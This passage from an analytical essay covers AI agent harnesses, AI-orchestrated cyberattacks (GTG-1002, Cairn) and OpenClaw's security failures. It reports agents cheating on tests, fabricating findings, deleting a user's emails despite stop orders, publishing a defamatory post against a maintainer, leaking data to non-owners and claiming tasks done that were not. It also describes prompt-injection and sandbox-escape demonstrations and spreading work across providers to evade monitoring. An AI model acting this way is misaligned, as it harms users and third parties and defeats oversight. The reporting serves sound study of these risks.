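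Notes from the same test-repair sessions also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent, while the less capable Sonnet 4.6's rose by only 4 points. Fable 5, the most capable model, cheated 18 per cent of the time without notes and 19 per cent with them. This suggests developers can train models to resist some of these effects, although Fable 5 also wrongly criticised more than half of the sound arguments after users had asked for rigour.

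These percentages don't measure how often memory causes trouble in practice, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that the notes didn't fit, the simulations were short, and the harness always loaded the note, whereas a real memory system might not retrieve it. They do show that a model's safety also depends on what is added to it after release. Nobody in these experiments altered a model, attacked it or wanted anything bad to happen. The developer had trained a model that behaved well on its own, and it became unsafe when the operator added an ordinary memory feature.

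A harness can also make a model safer. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an older generation of models on situations in which agents had previously done something risky. The models recognised the risk more than 98 per cent of the time when somebody described it to them, but acted safely in less than 26 per cent of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of the same model review each action before the harness carried it out, and GPT-4o's rate of safe action rose from 9 to 72 per cent without retraining. But like line 8 of the folder agent, such a reviewer protects people only as long as the operator leaves it in.

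### The measurement that would settle it

The dispute is about how far a finished model can improve after its developer stops working on it, so the best test would keep a model's weights fixed. The developer would record the model's best results at release, using the strongest harness it had. Independent teams would then spend a year building better harnesses, memories and tools for the same model, and run it on new tasks of the same difficulty. The tasks would have to include dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers. The teams would test agents that had built up notes from months of ordinary work, and would count unsafe actions as well as successes.

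METR's time horizons would provide a more useful unit than training compute. If horizons grow tenfold a year, as METR estimated in early 2026, one can express the value of a harness in months of ordinary progress:

```
months of progress = 12 × log10(horizon with new harness / horizon with old harness)
```

A harness that doubled the horizon would equal 3.6 months of model progress, and one that multiplied it by ten would equal a year. METR's evidence suggests that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 roughly no advantage over a plain loop. If the frozen model gained only a few months, the developer's tests would have been a good guide to what outsiders could build with it, and the deliberate-design premise would be roughly right about capability. If the model gained a year or more, or its conduct got much worse as its notes built up, the premise would fail even for a developer that had tested carefully.

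The experiment would need many harnesses. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 30,000 runs, mostly from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, to estimate how well the rankings would hold up under different conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of combinations of model and harness scored at least 0.94, but rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of tasks would have raised a model ranking's score by at most about 0.1, because most of the task sets had only two harnesses. The data couldn't show whether models or harnesses made more difference to overall scores, but they did suggest that which tasks an agent solves depends more on the harness than on the model. This matters if only a few of those tasks are dangerous.

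The SWE-bench leaderboard contains a crude version of the frozen-model test, because it lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine harnesses. The model scored 34 per cent in the worst and 63 per cent in the best, a gain too large for any developer to ignore safely. But Opus 4.5 scored 77 per cent in a hundred-line harness, so the newer model in a minimal loop still did better than the older one in the best harness entered. This comparison favours the developers, but it comes from ordinary software repair, where they have trained their models hardest. It is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from a model by building a harness for breaking into computers.

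## Who built the agents used in recent cyberattacks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its models to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had built their own harness for the models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

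### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic made both the model behind GTG-1002's agents and the harness, Claude Code, which it sells to programmers. The attackers wrote a framework around Claude Code that broke each operation into small tasks, gave them to several Claude agents at once and recorded progress. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks. The attackers connected these to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, and most of their own programming went into such connections. They also set the goal. By Anthropic's account, they chose their targets before developing the framework.

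Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based partly on its speed. At the busiest times, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, which nobody could do by hand. People approved the main steps, such as going from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the longer runs had the longer reviews, people accounted for 3 to 5 per cent of the total time.

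In Feng and colleagues' terms, the attackers were approvers. The attackers' framework, like line 8 of the folder agent, let a person refuse an action, but that person was an attacker, so the approval step did not protect the 30 targets.

Claude also kept a memory in text files, where it recorded what it had found and done, much as the folder agent uses `notes.txt`. This let an operation resume after several days or pass from one person to another. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

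Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They may be one reason so few of the 30 attempts succeeded.

Anthropic deliberately built most of this agent, as a defender of the deliberate-design premise can fairly point out. But Anthropic designed its part to write software, and the attackers adapted it for espionage by adding coordination, some free programs and a goal.

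### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail about them to classify them using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

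Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on three parts: the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The parts were added rather than multiplied so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim wouldn't score zero. A high score therefore means a case is worrying, but doesn't predict that an attack would succeed.

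The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also conclude that more people are using AI for attacks. That may be true, but the sample can't show it because it was chosen for its detail.

In 69 per cent of cases, these people had Claude help develop what they needed for an attack, usually malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network after breaking in, and those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. In the typical misuse, Claude was closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an autonomous attacker, because it produced something and a person decided what to do with it.

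GTG-1002 was the exception, with a risk score of 100. It used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation between technical skill and risk was almost the same, at 0.28. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart, because its framework linked the stages of an attack so that Claude could move from one to the next with little help.

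This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Most of it comes from one group, and the catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it in the other 831 accounts. The score also includes how much the model contributed, which tends to raise the score of any attacker who delegates nearly everything to it.

The finding is compatible with the evidence that elaborate harnesses add little to a good model's score on software repair. Those tests measure whether an agent can finish a task, whereas GTG-1002's framework let a few people run many tasks against many targets at once. A harness can greatly increase the number of attacks one person can manage without making the model any better at a single attack, so a developer that tests only the model's skill won't see that increase.

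Four in five people in the study had misused Claude Code, so most started with an agent that its developer had built and was selling. This counts against the idea that attackers usually assemble an agent from a bare model. People who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores, so using Claude Code did not distinguish the more dangerous people from the rest.

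The 80 per cent figure describes misuse of Claude and can't be applied to attackers in general. Anthropic sees only its own users, so its records leave out anyone who runs another company's model in a home-made harness. Agents also leave long logs, so a study that needs detailed cases may overrepresent attacks that used agents.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to write its own framework, but by September 2026 an attacker could skip much of that work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that public frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to people working alone.

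One of these groups, GTG-20006, appears to be the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. It used Claude to help build, run and repair its own malicious software. The person in charge stepped in mainly to revise the instructions that the Claude Code agents followed.

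Other attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They had separate tools and methods. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Another attacker ran attacks for about three weeks without paying for a model, using an access key stolen from a victim.

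Anthropic thinks that individuals in these cases sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This judgement is informed, but it isn't based on a comparison group. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and a state espionage service can recruit competent hackers without AI. Agents probably contributed more to the speed and scale of these operations than to the attackers' basic ability.

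People still did some of the work, choosing the targets and reviewing what the agents had stolen. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable ones.

All the attacks used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. Anthropic's restrictions on its strongest models may therefore be working, at least against the misuse it can detect.

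### A problem solver called Cairn

The clearest case of assembly came to light because some attackers forgot to set a password. In September 2026, the security company Gambit Security found several agent harnesses, including Cairn, on a criminal's server. Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, another security company, then searched the internet for Cairn control panels that anyone could open. His *Inside Cairn* (2026) describes more than 20 that he judged likely to be malicious.

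Cairn is open-source and has no necessary connection with hacking. Fagerland calls it a general problem-solving engine. The operator gives it a starting point and a goal, and several agents work towards the goal by repeating two steps:

1. An agent posts a fact that it has discovered on a shared board.
2. An agent posts an intent, meaning what it has decided to do next, and then does it.

All the agents can read the board, and the operator can add hints. For the folder agent's task, the starting point would be four unsorted files and the goal a tidy Downloads folder. "One file is an invoice" would be a fact, "create a Documents folder" an intent, and "leave screenshots alone" a hint. OpenAI's agents improvised a similar board in a software store before they attacked Hugging Face. Cairn's author deliberately built one for any kind of problem.

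Cairn's author, who goes by le1xia0, wrote on X that it "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that they did not intend any such use. Cairn's design makes this believable, but it also shows how little a framework author's intentions matter once the framework is public.

Fourteen of the panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects between them, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims Journal, attributes the operation to a single hacker. On 25 September, the hacker's agents began attacking shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October they had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the machinery maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja.

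The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, but the operation took more work than that suggests. Someone also had to run 14 panels, and Fagerland thinks the hacker had automated the supply of new targets. Even so, the agents did the slow part. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main site, so they searched old records for its other systems. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had got into one.

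### How good the evidence is

The count of more than 100 companies comes largely from the agents' own records, and Claude's fabrications in 2025 are a good reason not to accept an agent's report of a break-in without other evidence. There is some independent confirmation, however. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* that NorForge found a working backdoor on the site of a major parts supplier. SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins to Reuters, and Deere said it had taken remedial action after an incident. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a site that a contractor ran for it.

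Some of the break-ins were probably minor. SharkNinja said its affected site held only product-support information, and Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how much the hacker stole. Fagerland thinks the hacker aimed to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later. If so, an early count of stolen data would understate the harm.

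### Fifty dollars a break-in

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives the numbers behind NorForge's estimate of the cost. An average project used about $5 worth of model time, including projects that failed or stopped early, and about one in ten succeeded. So

```
cost per break-in = cost per attempt / success rate
                  = $5 / 0.10
                  = $50
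```

A hundred break-ins would then take about 1,000 attempts and cost $5,000. The reported totals were a little over 100 companies from a little over 1,200 sites, which suggests a success rate nearer to 8 per cent and a cost of about $60 per break-in.

These figures are rough because NorForge couldn't see how many tokens the agents used, and groups had different standards for counting a project as complete. The estimate also leaves out servers and the hacker's time. But even if each attempt cost twice as much and succeeded half as often, a break-in would cost only $200.

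The model's low price makes the five-dollar figure credible, even though successful projects took an average of 23 hours and some projects ran for more than five days. Antipov writes that the names of the hacker's processes point to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports off-peak prices of $0.60 per million tokens of output, $0.15 per million tokens of new input, and $0.003 per million tokens of input that the service had recently processed and stored.

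The last of these prices matters most to an agent, because a loop sends the model much the same text on every pass. Suppose an attempt takes 5,000 passes, each of which rereads 100,000 stored tokens, adds 2,000 new ones and produces 650 tokens of output:

| Type of token | Total | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 500 million | $0.003 | $1.50 |
| New input | 10 million | $0.15 | $1.50 |
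| Output | 3.25 million | $0.60 | $1.95 |
| All | 513 million | | $4.95 |

The sizes are invented, but they show that $5 could pay for a pass every 17 seconds for 23 hours. Without the discount on stored input, the same attempt would cost about $78, and a break-in would cost nearly $800. DeepSeek aimed its pricing at people running agents for honest purposes, but the pricing may have helped this hacker as much as anything in Cairn did.

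### Whose model it was

Reuters reported that the campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is a harness, and if it was sending its requests to DeepSeek's model, as Antipov's account suggests, then no Claude model was involved. Anthropic would have written some of the software but had no prompts to inspect, so the attack could be missing from all of its misuse reports even though it involved one of the company's best-known products.

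DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 9 September, 16 days before the campaign began. The new model was capable and worked with Cairn, which was already available, so the hacker did not need to train or alter anything.

Attackers had used DeepSeek's models before. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who ran one in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent scanned more than 460 targets, and the operation breached at least three organisations, according to CybersecAsia. Unit 42 found that the agent could pick targets and start attacks without help, but the break-ins with a confirmed effect came from the attacker's manual work. The attacker had also set up models from four other Chinese model families, so a refusal or ban by one provider might not have delayed the attacker much.

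### Who supplied what

| Case | Model | Harness | Tools | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic's Claude Code, inside the attackers' framework | Mostly open-source programs, which the attackers connected | Attackers |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Code, with the attackers' workflows | Mostly the attackers' own, built with Claude's help | Attackers |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Anthropic | Each affiliate's own set-up | Public programs and the affiliates' own | Attackers |
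| Telegram-controlled agent, 2026 | DeepSeek | Hermes Agent, open-source | Public programs and search services | Attacker |
| Main Cairn campaign, 2026 | Probably DeepSeek | Cairn, open-source, probably with Claude Code | Programs on the hacker's installation | Attacker |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, plus access the agents gained for themselves | OpenAI, as a test |

In the Hugging Face breach, one organisation supplied every part and nobody wanted an attack. In the other five cases, the attackers supplied the goal and somebody else had trained the model. Those five fit the intended-harm reading well because a person meant each system to do harm, but that person wasn't the developer, so the cases don't fit the reassuring conclusion that people draw from the deliberate-design premise.

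The premise holds up better than one might expect. The attackers decided what to use the agents for, but none of them created a competent agent from a model that its developer had meant only to answer questions. Anthropic sells its models for work as agents, and Franzen describes DeepSeek's as cheap to run as agents.

A harness for attacks needs very little that is specific to attacks. Claude Code is for programmers, Cairn is for any problem with a definable end, and Hermes Agent is a general framework. A developer could hardly keep such a program from criminals by leaving out dangerous features, because criminals and legitimate users rely on the same feature, which is that the agents keep working until they reach the goal.

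### The attackers nobody sees

The table is a poor basis for estimating how often attackers build their own agents. Three of the rows come from Anthropic's investigations of its own users. The DeepSeek cases came to light through carelessness. The Cairn hacker left the panels open, and the agent in Unit 42's case accidentally revealed its own working files. More careful people could be running the same software behind a password.

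Fagerland found no sign of state-sponsored activity on the open panels, and he notes that such attackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. Anthropic's cases suggest that he is right, because two of the groups in them were spying for governments. Skilled attackers who run their own copies of open-weight models are the hardest to find through either source, and they would be the strongest evidence against the premise.

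The companies that publish these findings also have something to sell. NorForge and Palo Alto Networks sell security, and Anthropic uses its own account of the 2025 campaign to argue that defenders need Claude. This is a reason to be wary of phrases like "a new world", Fagerland's description of the situation to Reuters, but a weaker reason to doubt the break-ins, especially those that the victims confirmed.

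Reports of similar attacks have continued. In August, according to Claims Journal, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial programming agent, to break into seven organisations. The series of attacks that led Fagerland to Cairn was larger. Reuters counted 25 companies and at least 600,000 stolen payment-card records, while Antipov counts at least 27 companies. In one of those break-ins, an automated attempt to remove traces of the intrusion deleted 180 database tables, including the backups, although the thieves were after card numbers and had no obvious reason to destroy the shop's records.

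## What happened when ordinary users ran their own agents

Unlike the Cairn hacker, who wanted a way into other people's shops, most people who ran their own agents in early 2026 wanted help with things like email. Many of them used OpenClaw, a free harness that began as a weekend project. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, short for "WhatsApp relay". By January it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic complained about the trademark, and renamed it OpenClaw three days later.

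The public discovered OpenClaw at about the same time. Kasabji's *The OpenClaw security crisis* reports that it drew two million visitors in one week and more than 180,000 GitHub stars within a few weeks, nearly as many as AutoGPT has collected since 2023. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* attributes its appeal to the fact that anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could give it a job, whereas earlier frameworks required people to write code.

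Steinberger himself advised, "Most non-techies should not install this." One of the project's maintainers warned that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely."

On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would stay open-source under a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* adds that OpenAI is giving the foundation money and technical help. OpenAI, a leading developer, now supports a harness that an outsider wrote, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

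### A timer, some text files and a shop for skills

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a collection of prompts, a connector and a timer. The connector links a model to messaging apps, email, calendars and the computer's command line. The user chooses the model, which Kasabji says is typically Claude, an OpenAI GPT model or DeepSeek.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the other parts work. The prompts are text files, including one called `SOUL.md`, that set out the agent's personality, its operating instructions and what it knows about its user. The harness shows them to the model on every turn. Other files hold long-term memories and a daily log. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Every 30 minutes, the timer starts a turn in which the model reads a checklist and acts if anything on it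 needs attention. The agent can also schedule its own tasks.

The folder agent stops at line 7 when it has no more tool requests, and it can't change the goal on line 1. An OpenClaw agent starts again half an hour later, possibly with instructions it has rewritten. Users can also add to its tools by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code that strangers publish on a marketplace called ClawHub.

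### How a private assistant ends up on the public internet

OpenClaw was meant to run on a person's own computer and to accept connections only from that computer. Many people wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, though, and some online influencers recommended renting a cheap server for it. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security company Bitsight, traces what tended to happen next:

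1. The user set OpenClaw to accept connections from other computers.
2. The browser showed an error. It recommended a private network, or a setting with the discouraging name `allowInsecureAuth`.
3. Some users turned that setting on. OpenClaw still asked for a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".
4. Others put a relay program in front of OpenClaw. The relay ran on the same machine, so OpenClaw treated every visitor as local and could let strangers in without a password.

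The installer displayed stern warnings, and Cruz thinks most people clicked past them. This is the best evidence that people readily grant an agent wide powers without knowing how to secure it. They weren't necessarily all beginners, since setting up a relay on a rented server takes a fair amount of computer knowledge.

Published counts of exposed installations range from under 2,000 to half a million. The lowest comes from the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The highest is in *ASTELD* (2026), which repeats a figure from other people's checks. Scans by three security companies, Bitsight, Censys (*OpenClaw in the Wild*) and SecurityScorecard (*How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*), produced counts in between. So did a later search of Censys's data by a security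 blogger, CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,800 | Late January | OECD | Installations that leaked keys and other data |
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Control pages with "Moltbot" or "clawdbot" in the title |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Every installation that appeared in at least one daily scan |
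| Over 40,000 | February | SecurityScorecard | Installations found in the first 24 hours of scanning |
| Over 135,000 | Later in February | SecurityScorecard | Running total on a page that updates every 15 minutes |
| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts | Installations that answered a probe in the previous day or so |
| Over 500,000 | Late March | *ASTELD* | Installations that others reported as facing the internet |

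Much of the difference is due to timing. Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so two careful counts taken a few days apart could differ twentyfold.

Cumulative counts are also larger than snapshots. Suppose 10,000 installations are online on any given day, and new ones replace 2,000 of them each day. A scanner that counts every installation it sees over 13 days, as Bitsight did, will report 10,000 + 12 × 2,000 = 34,000, although there were never more than 10,000 online at once.

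The totals also depend on what counts as one installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early total as 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" the day after the project was renamed OpenClaw, so it would have missed any that already had the new name.

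CyberDesserts compares counts from two different scanners to conclude that exposure fell by about half, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 at the end of March. Counts from Censys alone nearly tripled between January and March, although the search terms also changed. None of these counts explains why *ASTELD*'s half-million figure is eight times CyberDesserts' number from the same few days, and *ASTELD*'s figure is the least trustworthy of them.

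An exposed installation has not necessarily been broken into. Most of those that Censys found still required a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4 per cent as open to an attack that would let a stranger run commands on the machine, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company linked 549 installations to earlier breaches. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and received the first probes from attackers within minutes.

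### Skills written by strangers

In late January, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, and nobody reviewed the code. Koi Security, another security company, checked all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the number of malicious ones had passed 824.

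Kasabji gives that later figure as roughly 20 per cent of the marketplace, but 824 out of 10,700 is less than 8 per cent. The 20 per cent seems to come from a separate Bitdefender analysis, which found about 900 malicious packages and must have used a smaller total. The share of malicious skills may therefore have fallen from 12 per cent in January, even as their number more than doubled. A few people can produce numbers like these, since one account alone uploaded 354 malicious packages.

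The campaign used an old method: it tricked the user, so the agent hardly had to do anything. A skill would offer something popular, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube tool, and its instructions would list a "prerequisite" to install first. The user then pasted a command into their own computer, or opened a password-protected file, and installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent the Mac version of this program for $500 to $1,000 a month.

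Some malicious skills also used the agent itself by targeting OpenClaw's memory and personality files, where an attacker's instructions can stay until the agent reads them in a later session. The agent can do this without anyone being logged in or clicking on anything. OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to scan new skills.

These are counts of malicious packages, and nobody has published a comparable count of victims. Even so, the marketplace is the clearest case of criminals exploiting ordinary OpenClaw users on a large scale.

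### MITRE's four cases

MITRE (2026), the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, investigated OpenClaw in February and described four incidents:

- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of control pages open to the internet, read the passwords for connected services and got full control of the agent's container (a walled-off part of the computer) by chatting with the agent.
- On 26 January, researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration. They exploited a weakness in the marketplace to make it look trustworthy, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
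- On 1 February, a researcher disclosed that a single click on a malicious link could hand over an installation. The attacker could turn off the user's confirmations, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself.
- On 3 February, researchers at the company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran a script, which added lasting instructions to its prompts and let an outsider send it new orders.

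Researchers carried out all four attacks, which show what an attacker could do but give little evidence of how often it happens. MITRE labels most of the techniques involved "demonstrated" and only a few "realized". SecurityWeek notes that the project had fixed the one-click flaw before it was disclosed, though many people were still running old versions.

Security experts disagree about how new these risks are. MITRE thinks agents create "entirely new" routes of attack, while Trend Micro says OpenClaw adds no new categories of risk but amplifies existing ones. SecurityScorecard goes further and says the immediate risk is "not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure".

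SecurityScorecard is mostly right about the harms on record. Stolen passwords, unpatched software and malicious downloads are much older than AI agents, and none of them requires a system with goals. But it separates autonomy from access too sharply, because people gave OpenClaw their email, files and passwords so that it could act without them. MITRE also found weaknesses that matter only in an agent. OpenClaw stored text from web pages the same way as its user's instructions, with no record of which to trust, and it could delete files or send data out without approval.

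### "Confirm before acting"

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost part of her inbox in February with no attacker involved. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots that Willison describes show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

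Yue attributes this to the size of the inbox. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one reached the limit of how much text the model could take in. The harness then compressed the text, a step known as compaction, and her instruction was lost. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, but that evidently wasn't enough here.

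The folder agent has a safeguard that Yue's agent lacked. Compaction could remove "Delete nothing" from the folder agent's goal, just as it could remove Yue's request for confirmation, because both are only text. But line 8 of the folder agent is program code that asks the user before each action, and the harness runs it however much text the model has lost.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. In two later replies quoted in the article, Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, so she wasn't sure she had the whole explanation. Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved a rule to get approval first, but that rule was also only text.

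Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope there is for everyone else if Yue has trouble with an agent. The question is fair, though Yue's job probably made her more willing to experiment. Her case still suggests that expertise in AI does little to stop people from giving an agent too much freedom. Some companies, including Meta, have banned OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*.

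### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting program, as a volunteer. In February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the project. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set that task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

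The agent included invented facts in the roughly 1,100-word post and tried to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code. It later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent.

The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's `SOUL.md`. The operator called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and schedule its own reminders for almost everything. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it "you should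 act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

The `SOUL.md` file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI intimidate it. It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. It contained no jailbreak or instruction to harm anyone. The operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared, and the agent may have written it, since OpenClaw's default file includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve."

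Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes 59 hours of continuous activity, long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them, and a clear difference in style between the agent's writing and the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, had good reason to play down their own part, and released no logs of what they told the agent.

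Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference which account is true, because either way harassment has become easy and hard to trace. That may be so for the victims, but the difference matters a great deal for the premise that agents are dangerous only by design. If the operator ordered the post, a person used a tool to hurt somebody. If they didn't, an ordinary goal, a boastful personality file and a rejection were enough to produce an attack nobody asked for. The agent would still not have had an aim of its own in any strong sense, since the operator wanted the code accepted. But it would have treated a person as an obstacle, much as OpenAI's agents treated a locked server, and put pressure on him.

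No developer designed the agent MJ Rathbun. Its operator switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. Monitoring by providers, which should be an advantage of hosted models, is much weaker when each provider sees only part of an agent's activity.

Jack Luo, a computer science student, had a milder experience with an OpenClaw agent he had set up to explore what it could do. He told reporters that, without his explicit direction, it had created a profile for him on a dating site for agents and was screening possible matches. He didn't think the profile portrayed him authentically.

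### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

Stories like these depend on what operators choose to reveal. Shapira and colleagues' study is more useful because the researchers ran the agents themselves and kept the conversations. Four of the six OpenClaw agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches.

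Much of the trouble came from agents obeying people who weren't their owners. One agent, told by a researcher about an urgent technical problem he had invented, sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead.

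An agent called Ash did more damage while trying to keep a secret. A researcher who wasn't its owner told it the secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it proposed resetting its whole email account, and the researcher agreed. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. The reset had removed Ash's own access to its email, which the owner had to set up again by hand.

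On another occasion, Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him the changes and agreed to leave the server, but refused to erase its entire memory file. It stayed on the server only because its owner stepped in.

Some failures were less alarming than they sound. In one test, a researcher got two agents to answer each other's messages for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. At the DeepSeek output price available to the Cairn hacker, those tokens would cost less than four cents. More worryingly, agents answered passing requests by starting background programs with no stopping condition, then reported that the job was done.

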